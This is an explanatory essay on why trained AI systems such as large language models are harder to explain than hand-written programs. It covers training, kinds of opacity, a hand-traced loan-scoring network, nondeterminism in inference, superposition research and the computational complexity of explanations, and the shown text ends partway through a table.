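# Why trained AI systems are unlike ordinary software, and why their inner workings are hard to explain

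## Programs, trained networks and the claim that they differ

For most of its history, software has consisted of instructions that people wrote. A programmer writes source code in a formal language such as Python, and other programs translate it into operations that a processor carries out. A food-delivery app shows a tipping button after a customer places an order because somebody wrote a line of code that makes it appear then. If the button appears at the wrong moment, an engineer can look for the faulty line, and perhaps for a colleague's note explaining why the line is there.

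Most of the systems now called artificial intelligence (AI) are made differently from ordinary software. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a long calculation whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers write down the form of the calculation, and an automatic process called training finds the numbers. Some people who build these networks, and some philosophers who study them, believe that being made this way makes the networks opaque in a way that ordinary software is not.

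### How a network computes and how training shapes it

The adjustable numbers are called the network's parameters, or weights. The network's basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that replaces any negative sum with zero. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, the neuron's output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Neurons in the next layer do the same with these outputs, using their own weights. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and one complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the network computes new activations for each input.

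A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The forward pass takes the tokens so far and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the forward pass again, building the answer one token at a time. Nearly all current large language models use a design called the transformer. It alternates between attention, in which the calculation at one position in the text draws on earlier positions, and a step that treats each position separately. Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a trained network with fixed weights in theory gives the same output for the same input. Developers deliberately add variety by drawing at random among the candidate tokens, and rounding differences in the hardware can add more.

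The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reduced the whole procedure, including training, to 200 lines of Python in *microgpt* (February 2026). The program trains on about 32,000 first names, and its tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name. The network has 4,192 parameters, which start as small random numbers. Karpathy sets the seed, the number that determines the random choices, to 42, so others can repeat them exactly.

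Each training step then takes one name, runs the forward pass letter by letter and computes the loss, a measure of how poor the predictions were. At each position the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the letter that came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p approaches 0. Backpropagation, a method from calculus, then works out for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter alone rose slightly. If the rate of change for one parameter is 4, raising it by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.004, so the program lowers the parameter a little. It adjusts all 4,192 parameters at once in this way and goes on to the next name. Over 1,000 steps the loss falls from about 3.3, the value for blind guessing among 27 tokens, to about 2.37. This means that the probability given to the right letter rises from roughly 4 percent to a typical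 9 percent. By then the program produces invented names such as "kamon", "karia" and "vialan", although nobody wrote a rule about vowels or endings.

Large language models also begin with next-token prediction, but on far more text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (April 2025) puts the number of predictions in the trillions. This training makes a network good at continuing documents but not necessarily at answering questions, so developers train it further with a reward signal, a score given to the network's own outputs. The network produces an answer, a separate procedure scores it, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent. According to *How models are made*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, the score may come from a reward model, which is a cheap substitute for human preference,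 or from an automated check, such as whether code passes its tests. The slides cite a 2022 study in which human raters preferred InstructGPT, a model of 1.3 billion parameters with this later training, to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained only on next-token prediction. The comparison covered one set of prompts, but it gives an idea of how much a reward signal can change, even though the signal only grades an answer and contains no account of how to produce a better one.

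A language model therefore consists of the short code that trains and runs it, which a patient reader can follow in full, and a much larger set of parameters. In October 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described nanochat, another of Karpathy's projects, which covers every stage of a ChatGPT-style system, including the web page, in about 8,000 lines of code. Its network has about 561 million parameters. Nanochat has 40 times as much code as microgpt but more than 130,000 times as many parameters, and Karpathy says modern language models have hundreds of billions. The code fixes which multiplications and additions take place, but the parameters determine whether the result is fluent prose or gibberish, as Quanta Magazine explains.

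### Amodei's claim, and Turing's version of it

The best-known recent statement of the difference is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei argued that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, is opaque in a way fundamentally unlike ordinary programs. He wrote that a video game character's lines and a delivery app's tipping option exist "because a human specifically programmed them in". When an AI system summarises a financial document, however, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others, or why it sometimes makes mistakes despite usually being accurate. He quoted his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compared the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. He added that anyone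 who looks inside finds "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

The passage makes two claims. The first, that people wrote the tipping button but did not write the summary, is a matter of record, and the account of training above supports it. Amodei limits this claim in a footnote that lists what developers do choose: the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. The second claim, that nobody knows why the summary came out as it did, does not follow from the first alone, because people could in principle fully understand something they did not design. The essay supports this second claim with the testimony of a well-placed insider more than with an argument. Amodei also has a stake, since the essay appeals for more research into the inner workings of networks, a field in which Anthropic hopes for a commercial advantage.

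He also does not say that understanding is impossible. The phrase "at a specific or precise level" allows for partial knowledge, and the same essay describes cases in which researchers followed some of a model's internal steps. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on reliable methods for diagnosing problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. The claim to test is therefore that trained AI systems are opaque now, for a reason that does not apply to hand-written programs.

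Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but the idea is as old as the study of machine intelligence. Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by their conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The paper's third section discusses what should count as a machine. Turing wanted to include one that works but "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors" because they had used a largely experimental method. But if every technique were allowed, a human reared from a single cell might also qualify, so he limited his test to digital computers.

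The idea returns in the seventh section, on learning machines, where it applies to digital computers. Turing describes ordinary programming as asking a person how to do a task and translating the answer into a table of instructions, so someone must already know the method. He estimated that writing a program for his test by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, and as a quicker method he proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it. Part of the education would use rewards and punishments. A reward would make whatever had just preceded it more likely to recur, much as a modern reward signal does. Turing also noted that such signals convey little, since a pupil that receives nothing else gets no more information than the number of rewards and punishments.

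Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have "a clear mental picture of the state of the machine" at each moment, though he added that people achieve this only "with a struggle".

Turing also addressed the objection that learning cannot change a machine's rules if those rules are fixed. He replied that the basic rules stay the same and that learning changes more modest rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity". This fits present systems well, because a language model's code corresponds to the fixed rules and its parameters to the changeable ones. But some of the changeable contents Turing imagined were sentences a person could have read, such as "Everything that teacher says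 is true", whereas parameters are only numbers. In that respect, the ignorance he foresaw was less severe than the kind Amodei describes.

### Which opacity, and which explanation

People call automated systems opaque for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with how the systems are trained. The standard division comes from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which covers systems that classify and rank people and messages, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. Burrell distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies and states, the reader's lack of technical knowledge, and the opacity that arises from machine learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they operate.

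Even a simple program can be opaque if its code is secret. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. Turing himself could read its instructions. Disclosing the code removes this kind of opacity, and teaching people to read code removes the kind that comes from not knowing how. Neither is enough to explain a trained network. A competent programmer who trains nanochat at home can inspect the code, the data and all 561 million parameters, but still cannot readily explain why the network produces one word rather than another. Amodei's claim concerns only opacity in this stricter sense, where people cannot say why a system produced an output even with full access to it.

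Full access includes access to the training process, which raises a related problem. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity, in which people do not know what patterns in the world the finished network encodes, from learning opacity, in which they do not understand how the weights evolved during training. The philosophical paper *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) credits Søgaard with a similar distinction, between why a network gives a certain output for a given input and why its parameters have the values they do. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of training: its sensitivity to the starting weights, the feedback by which each adjustment affects later ones, and its sensitivity to the data. Havlík cites a 2021 experiment on the first property, in which changing a single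 starting weight by about one part in ten billion could have the same effect as drawing all the weights anew. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a training method without these properties would be a fundamentally different method. Their argument is about the history of the parameters, and a person might work out what the finished network does without being able to reconstruct that history.

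Much of the disagreement about whether anyone can explain a network comes from different meanings of "explain". It can mean listing the steps that led to an output, naming the mechanism that produced it, or saying what purpose someone had in including a part. One engineer can usually do all three for the tipping button, so the differences between them are easy to miss.

A complete list of the steps a trained network took doesn't explain why it took them. A computer can in principle record every multiplication and addition in a forward pass. Such a complete record of the steps a machine took to reach one output is called a trace. Popular accounts sometimes deny that this is possible. The engineering review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a *Guardian* editorial from New Year's Day 2019, which held that people can debug conventional programs by reconstructing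 "all the little steps" and that neural networks "can't even in principle be debugged that way". This is false if it means that nobody can recover the steps. The editorial has a stronger case where it asks for an understanding of why each step happened. Researchers can read all of a network's parameters and record its activations for any prompt, but, as Quanta Magazine put it, the numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

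The trace lacks a mechanism, meaning an account, in terms a person can follow, of which parts do what and how they combine. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, propose that such an account has to be compact. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found comparably short rules for judging positions in the board game Go. Lillicrap and Kording argue that networks that play Go or recognise photographs have absorbed a great deal of detail from a complicated world, and that there may be no short description that preserves their skill. They say practitioners had a complete description of these networks but did not understand how they worked, while the code, under 100 lines for a network that can learn to recognise objects, was easy to teach to students.

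Lillicrap and Kording wrote before most of the research on language models, and they allowed that someone might one day succeed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are making the attempt, trying to work out from a network's parameters and activations how it computes its outputs. They usually start with features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, commonly as patterns across many neurons. Amodei gives the example of hesitation in a piece of text. How far this work can get is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between toy networks and commercial ones.

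A programmer also writes each line of code for a reason. For example, microgpt subtracts the largest score from every score before turning them into probabilities. Karpathy explains that this leaves the result unchanged and keeps the numbers from growing too large for the computer. He can give a reason like this for every line of the file because he had it in mind when he wrote the line. He cannot do so for any of the 4,192 parameters. The most anyone can say of a parameter is that a series of small adjustments, each meant to reduce the loss, left it at its present value. Interpretability research may discover what a group of parameters contributes to the output, but it cannot recover a designer's reason for their values, because there never was one. Large hand-written programs also contain lines whose reasons everyone has forgotten, but an engineer studying those lines is looking for reasons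 that once existed.

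## Tracing one output through a program and through a network

A lender could automate its loan decisions with either kind of system, so one refusal can show how a hand-written program and a network differ. Suppose a bank turns away anyone whose income is below 30,000 and whose debt is above 10,000. A programmer can write the policy like this:

```
if income < 30000 and debt > 10000:
    refuse("income under 30,000 with debt over 10,000")
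else:
    accept()
```

An applicant has an income of 25,000 and a debt of 15,000. The program compares each figure with its limit, finds both conditions true and runs the second line. An engineer can later read the code to see why the bank turned this person down. The code doesn't show why the income limit is 30,000, but somebody chose that figure, and the bank can ask that person or look up the policy. Some industries rely less on memory. Under aviation rules, for example, engineers link critical code to written requirements.

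A very small network can make the same kind of decision. In the example below, x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, both in tens of thousands. The weights are invented rather than learned through training.

h₁ = max(0, 0.8x₁ − 1.1x₂ + 0.3)

h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.2)

score = 1.2h₁ − 1.4h₂ − 0.5

The constants at the ends of the lines are parameters too, which makes nine in all. For the same applicant, x₁ is 2.5 and x₂ is 1.5. The first unit gives 2.00 − 1.65 + 0.30 = 0.65, and the second gives −1.25 + 1.35 + 0.20 = 0.30. The score is 0.78 − 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.14, and a negative score means the loan is refused.

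The complete trace consists of six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons with zero. It contains no stated reason for the output. The figure of 30,000 does not appear in it, and 0.65 is neither an amount of money nor a judgement about the applicant.

### A formula for each pattern

A little algebra is still enough to explain this network. Both units came out positive for this applicant, so the two max operations changed nothing and can drop out. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

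score = 1.66x₁ − 2.58x₂ − 0.42.

For applicants like this one, the network weighs debt about one and a half times as heavily as income. An income of about 25,850 with the same debt, or a debt of about 14,450 with the same income, would have been enough for the network to accept the application. The written program would still refuse the loan in both cases, so the network has not simply reproduced the bank's rule.

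In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a real refusal of this kind. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes an Austrian mobile phone operator that turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation that let them understand and challenge the decision. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and the court suggested showing customers how different data would have changed their score. Unlike the trace, the sentence about an income of 25,850 is an explanation of that sort. A company's duty to explain does not depend on whether training produced the scoring formula.

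The formula above holds only while both units are active. Each combination of active and inactive units has its own:

| Active units | Score |
|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 1.66x₁ − 2.58x₂ − 0.42 |
| h₁ only | 0.96x₁ − 1.32x₂ − 0.14 |
| h₂ only | 0.70x₁ − 1.26x₂ − 0.78 |
| neither | −0.5 |

Someone with an income of 60,000 and a debt of 10,000 falls under the second formula, where an extra 10,000 of income adds 0.96 to the score instead of 1.66. The last row never applies to a real applicant, because both units switch off only if income is negative. Three short formulas therefore describe the network's output for every real applicant.

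The number of formulas can grow quickly as units are added. With two inputs, the boundary between a unit's active and inactive states is a straight line across the plane of possible incomes and debts. These lines cut the plane into pieces, each with its own pattern of active and inactive units. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) gives the maximum number of pieces for m lines as m(m − 1)/2 + m + 1, which is 5,051 for 100 units. More inputs allow far more patterns. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the maximum for one layer of n units and d inputs, a result from 1975, as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d). This sum equals 2ⁿ when there are at least as many inputs as units, so for 100 units and 100 or more inputs the maximum is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 million trillion trillion.

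These figures are upper limits, and real networks may stay well below them. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that, for networks with random starting weights, the average number of patterns has an upper limit that does not rise with the number of layers. Many of the formulas may also be nearly the same. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) proves that every pattern in a network of this type has its own linear formula, however many layers there are, and extracts the formulas from trained networks. One network had four layers of 40 units and learned from about 7,900 credit records with 35 inputs each. Those records fell under 7,423 different formulas, almost one per borrower.

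Sudjianto and colleagues then merged neighbouring formulas with similar coefficients and fitted a new one to each merged group. Only one group remained, and they could fit it with a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Over 100 repetitions, the merged models ranked new borrowers slightly better than the networks did, scoring 0.805 against 0.800 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On a set of home loans, a network of ten units had 62 formulas, which merged into three. The underlying relationship can therefore be simple even when a network has a very large number of patterns. But because the merged formulas are new fits to the data, they show that a simpler model would have been enough, and do not exactly reproduce what the network computed for each borrower.

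Large language models have more complicated units, but Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtained a similar formula from several of them, the largest with 70 billion parameters. He ran a model on one prompt and froze certain parts of the calculation, including the attention weights, at the values they took for that prompt. This reduced the calculation to a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the input tokens. At the higher of two numerical precisions, the sum matched the model's output to about one part in a million. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the largest components of the formula corresponded to input words such as "bridge" and "Marin" and to possible next words such as "most".

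This formula is valid only for the exact prompt that produced it. For a model with three billion parameters, it contains more than nine million coefficients per input token, although Golden found that a few components account for most of its effect. Because the attention weights are frozen, the formula also doesn't explain why they took those values. The algebra that fully explained the loan network therefore gives only a partial description of a language model.

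### Operations by the billion

As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Karpathy's microgpt has 4,192 parameters, so it needs about 8,400 operations per letter, which a person doing one per second could finish in under two and a half hours. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 200 billion parameters needs about 400 billion operations per token. At one per second, that would take about 12,700 years, and an answer may run to hundreds of tokens.

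A long calculation can still be understood. A laptop playing a film also performs billions of operations a second, and nobody reads those either. But the engineers who wrote the player can explain it because they divided the code into named parts with known jobs, and they can use their tools to find the relevant part.

One of these tools, the breakpoint, pauses the program at a chosen line so that an engineer can look at the values it holds. A breakpoint on the refusal line of the loan program would show an income of 25,000 and a debt of 15,000. A stack trace lists the functions in progress at a given moment, each with the function that called it. In a larger loan system, it might show that the refusal came from an affordability check run while processing a new application. An engineer can often tell from the function names where to look.

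Engineers use breakpoints and stack traces to find mistakes in a language model's code, as they do with other programs. But a breakpoint in the middle of a forward pass shows arrays of thousands of numbers, identified only by position. The stack trace shows a multiplication inside a layer inside the forward pass, and it looks the same whether the model is translating a poem or inventing a court case.

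Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run on a set of test inputs. If a bank tests its loan program only on people who earn 50,000, the refusal line never runs, and the coverage report shows that it was missed. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed in *DeepXplore* that line coverage reveals little about networks. They tested 15 networks that classified handwritten digits and photographs, steered cars or detected malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of each network's Python code, and one was enough for most networks. The same ten inputs strongly activated at most about a third of the neurons in any network, and no more than 1.5 percent in the three that classified photographs. A network's code applies the same operations to every input, so a test can run all of it and still miss most of what the network learned.

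Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute, meaning the share of neurons that the tests activate. They assumed that each neuron tends to learn its own feature, but superposition, in which features share neurons, weakens that assumption. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) questions whether higher neuron coverage improves tests, and *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) concludes that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective. An untested line in the loan program corresponds to an untested rule, but nobody has shown that a neuron left inactive by the tests also corresponds to one.

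Many current models use learned routing, which most networks in 2017 lacked. These models contain alternative blocks of parameters, usually called experts, and a small trained component selects a few of them for each token. The number of operations per token depends on the parameters in use, so the estimate of 400 billion does not apply to a routed model with 200 billion parameters in total. Different inputs take different paths through such a model, and engineers can record those paths. But scores computed with learned weights determine each path, so the record contains no readable condition like "income < 30000".

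### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot often gives different answers to the same question, whereas the loan program always gives the same answer. Engineers can remove the causes of this variation, which are separate from what makes the chatbot opaque.

Most of the variation comes from the deliberate random draw among candidate tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Engineers can also keep the randomness but make it repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, that lets users attach a seed to a request and get the same answer again.

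Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different answers because of rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

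The order changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together. In September 2025 Willison quoted an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that outputs differ primarily because the size of these batches varies with the load on the server. *The Unseen Variable*, a second-hand account of the company's test, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. After the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34 percent in its own version of this fix.

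The thousand identical answers were no easier to explain than the eighty different ones. Conversely, a programmer could add a line to the loan program that accepts one in a hundred refused applicants at random. Nobody could then predict every decision, but anyone who read the code could explain them. Repeatable outputs do help people study networks, because a researcher can change one word of a prompt and be sure that any difference in the answer comes from that change.

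### Is there anything left to explain?

Some people conclude that a network is already understood because its every weight and operation is available. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott describes how one reviewer took this view of a paper he had submitted on how language models work out the meaning of words in context. The reviewer objected that researchers already know, more or less, how transformers work, so there was no need to study their mechanisms further. The other reviewers disagreed, and Trott does not think the opinion is widespread.

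Trott accepts that researchers can know every weight and operation, but says they do not know which abilities will develop as a by-product of learning to predict words, or how the weights produce those abilities. He compares a model to a machine of cogs and levers that engineers adjust until it emits the right exhaust fumes. They then discover that it has also learned to drive, and although they can see every cog, they do not know which ones steer it.

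The reviewer is right that no information is missing, because the loan network's nine parameters determine the score of every possible applicant. But someone still had to work out from them that debt counts one and a half times as heavily as income for some applicants, just as someone who knows the axioms of geometry still has to prove the theorems. The loan network took only a few lines of algebra. Nobody has managed anything comparable for a large language model, and a list of all its weights does not show how to begin.

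Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, starts from the same list and goes to the other extreme. He argues that any theory of a large network would be a catalogue of billions of weights, and that getting a prediction from it would require running the network, so nobody could ever prove anything general about the network's behaviour. He compares such a network to a calculator that looks up answers in a huge table of unknown origin, where 120 correct answers give no assurance about the next one.

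Worden's argument would also apply to small networks, and the loan network is a counterexample. In all four of its formulas, the coefficient of income is positive or zero and the coefficient of debt is negative or zero. The score also does not jump where one formula gives way to another. So more income can never lower the score, and more debt can never raise it. This general property holds for infinitely many applicants whose scores nobody has computed. Worden limits his claim to large networks, where proofs like this are much harder to find, but the length of the catalogue alone does not show that none exist. The network for credit records had about 6,400 parameters, and a single formula predicted the outcomes at least as well.

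In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, the philosopher Rémy Demichelis (2024) questions whether it makes sense to ask for an explanation at all. He writes that nobody can say what the number 0.42 means at "neuron 456", and that it means nothing. His argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people learn words by using them in particular situations, and that no complete set of rules governs their use. Engineers could not write down rules for recognising a cat, so they trained networks on examples. Demichelis concludes that asking why neuron x gives result y, and how it influences decision z, "makes no more sense" than asking for the missing rule. The system answers as it does because people showed it examples and asked for the statistically most efficient route.

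We can ask how a neuron influences an output without asking for a tidy rule for calling something a cat, which may well not exist. In the loan network, h₁ is 0.65 because this applicant's income outweighs the debt by a certain margin under that unit's weights. It adds 0.78 to the score, so if h₁ had been zero, the score would have been −0.92 instead of −0.14. These are meaningful answers, even though nobody gave h₁ a purpose. In a large model, a single neuron may be the wrong unit to ask about because of superposition, but that is a reason to look for better units.

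Demichelis's example of an image classifier also counts against the stronger reading of his claim. The classifier confused snowy landscapes with wolves because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. "Because of the snow" is a good answer to why the system saw a wolf, and an engineer could act on it by adding pictures of wolves on grass. Demichelis would call this an interpretation, because he reserves "explanation" for complete and unambiguous accounts. He considers interpretations useful, and morally necessary where systems discriminate against people. He also recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story about a map as large as the empire it depicts, which later generations found useless. A full trace of a language model is likewise too large to be useful.

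## What mathematics shows about finding meaning in the parameters

A usable explanation of a network has to identify some of its parts and describe what they do. But the parts have no names, and their order has no meaning. In the loan network, h₁ has incoming weights of 0.8 and −1.1, and h₂ has −0.5 and 0.9. If an engineer swaps the two units, along with all the weights into and out of them, every applicant still gets the same score. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways and a layer of 100 in about 10¹⁵⁸, all with identical outputs.

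The sizes of the weights are partly arbitrary as well. Suppose the engineer multiplies the incoming weights and the constant term of h₁ by ten, so that h₁ becomes max(0, 8x₁ − 11x₂ + 3), and divides its outgoing weight by ten, from 1.2 to 0.12. For the applicant in the example, h₁ is now 6.5 instead of 0.65, but it still adds 0.78 to the score.

Layers that apply no cutoff at zero allow even more freedom to change the weights without changing the outputs, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose one neuron holds a quantity a and another holds b. An engineer can change the weights so that the neurons hold 0.71(a + b) and 0.71(a − b), which rotates the plane of activations by 45 degrees, and then adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The outputs stay the same, but both neurons now respond to both quantities. The channel that carries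 activations from one transformer layer to the next has this freedom. A cutoff on each neuron removes it and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons during training, though they often don't.

So nobody can infer a meaning from a unit's position or the raw size of a weight. A sound explanation has to rest on facts that stay the same after the swap and the rescaling, such as the loan network's score for applicants who activate both units, which is still 1.66x₁ − 2.58x₂ − 0.42. A programmer can similarly rename every variable in an ordinary program without changing what it does, but the names in source code usually show what the variables are for, and trained units have no names.

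### Three features in two neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic began studying language models, its researchers found some neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a mix of many words and concepts. Superposition is the leading explanation for this mixing.

In a simple example, a network represents three features, A, B and C, with two neurons that have no cutoff of their own. Each feature has a pair of numbers: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. Drawn as arrows, these pairs have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. When a feature is active, the network adds its pair to the activations of the two neurons. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's pair and adds the products.

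If only A is active, the neurons hold 1 and 0. A reads 1, and B and C each read −0.5, which a cutoff at zero removes. If A and B are both active, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and both neurons hold 0, as they do when none is active. No method of reading the neurons can tell those two cases apart, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

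These errors matter little when features are rare. If each feature is active in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 0.7 percent of inputs. Giving A and B a neuron each and ignoring C causes an error whenever C is active, which is 5 percent of inputs. For features that are either absent or fully active, the average squared error is about 0.004 with sharing and 0.05 without. If each feature is active half the time, however, the error is 0.56 with sharing and 0.5 without, so ignoring C is better.

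The neurons are hard to interpret one at a time. The first neuron holds 1 for A and −0.5 for either B or C, so someone who finds −0.5 there cannot tell whether B or C is active without also checking the second neuron.

Wider layers make room for disproportionately more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons if small overlaps are tolerable. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats an incorrect estimate that 100 dimensions could easily hold 100,000 directions at 88 to 92 degrees from one another. A bound from 1974, which Shi and colleagues set out, implies that among so many directions at least one pair must be more than five degrees from perpendicular. The bound weakens as layers get wider, though, and language models have far more than 100 dimensions.

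### What happened when researchers trained such networks

The idea is older than 2022. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces its modern version to work by Arora and by Goh on how networks represent words. But Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown it in a trained network.

Their networks compressed a list of features into a smaller number of hidden activations, then rebuilt the list with the same weights, setting any negative results to zero. Because they generated the data, they knew what the features were. Each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They varied that probability and how much each feature counted in the loss.

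"Toy Models of Superposition" describes an experiment on networks with five features and two hidden activations. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones separate directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final step that sets negative outputs to zero never stored more features than it had dimensions. With 400 features and 30 hidden activations, the features formed small groups shaped like pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The arrangements changed abruptly, much like phase changes in physics.

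They then asked whether a network could calculate with features stored in this way. The network had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method needs two neurons per feature, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. Every neuron served a single feature when the features were always active, but when they were active 0.1 percent of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic, meaning that it served many features. At frequencies in between, the layer contained both kinds of neuron, as researchers had seen in real networks.

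Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results on storage, though Redwood found that the points of change looked quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues describe a later proof that the number of dimensions needed to store features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, as long as few are active at once. But if a network of fixed depth must be able to calculate any of a certain family of logical combinations, its number of neurons has to grow at least roughly with the square root of the number of results. A layer can therefore store many more features than such a network can compute.

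### From toy networks to language models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and thought the neat geometry might be specific to their setup. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Some of the best quantitative support comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). Liu, Liu and Gore built a toy network in which they could adjust how much features shared space. When all features shared space, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the network's width, meaning its number of dimensions, over a wide range of data, so doubling the width halved the loss. The geometric reason is that the average squared overlap between many directions spread evenly through m dimensions is about 1/m. In four families of open language models, the loss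 fell in inverse proportion to the width raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1.

That comparison treats each token as a feature and looks at the final layer, where more than 50,000 tokens have to share at most a few thousand dimensions. Shi and colleagues object that the measurements do not show what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network, and that the prediction depends on how often different features occur. Width may also affect which features a network stores. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), wide toy networks represented every feature, while narrow ones represented one group and almost ignored the others, even though all the features were statistically alike.

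Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because the rotation described earlier makes both neurons respond to both quantities even though there are no more features than neurons and the feature directions do not overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, provided some method can still recover the features. How well this works depends on the method. If two features share one neuron with weights of 1 and −1, a method that applies cutoffs recovers both unless they occur together, but a method limited to a weighted sum explains only half the variation in each, however rare they are. So failing to find a feature with a simple linear method does not show that the feature is absent.

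Even if researchers found every feature, they would still have to work out how the features connect. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that when features share neurons, the weights linking one layer's features to the next layer's must share space too. Many of the links a researcher finds will therefore do nothing useful and exist only because of this sharing. When they trained a toy network twice from different random seeds, the useful links appeared both times, but the other links differed between runs. That suggests a way to tell them apart, but ten million features in each of two layers allow 100 trillion possible links, and they expect to need billions of features. They say this may be the fundamental bottleneck to understanding a whole model, as opposed to a single response, though they ask readers to treat the informal note with low confidence.

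### How much computing an explanation takes

Even with every parameter in hand, a question about a network may take too long to answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds of model that take yes-or-no inputs, such as the answers on an application form. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions. A linear model adds up weighted answers and compares the total with a threshold. The third kind was a network of the same type as the loan network. They proved how hard it is to answer certain questions about a single decision:

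| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k answers reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k answers that settles the decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
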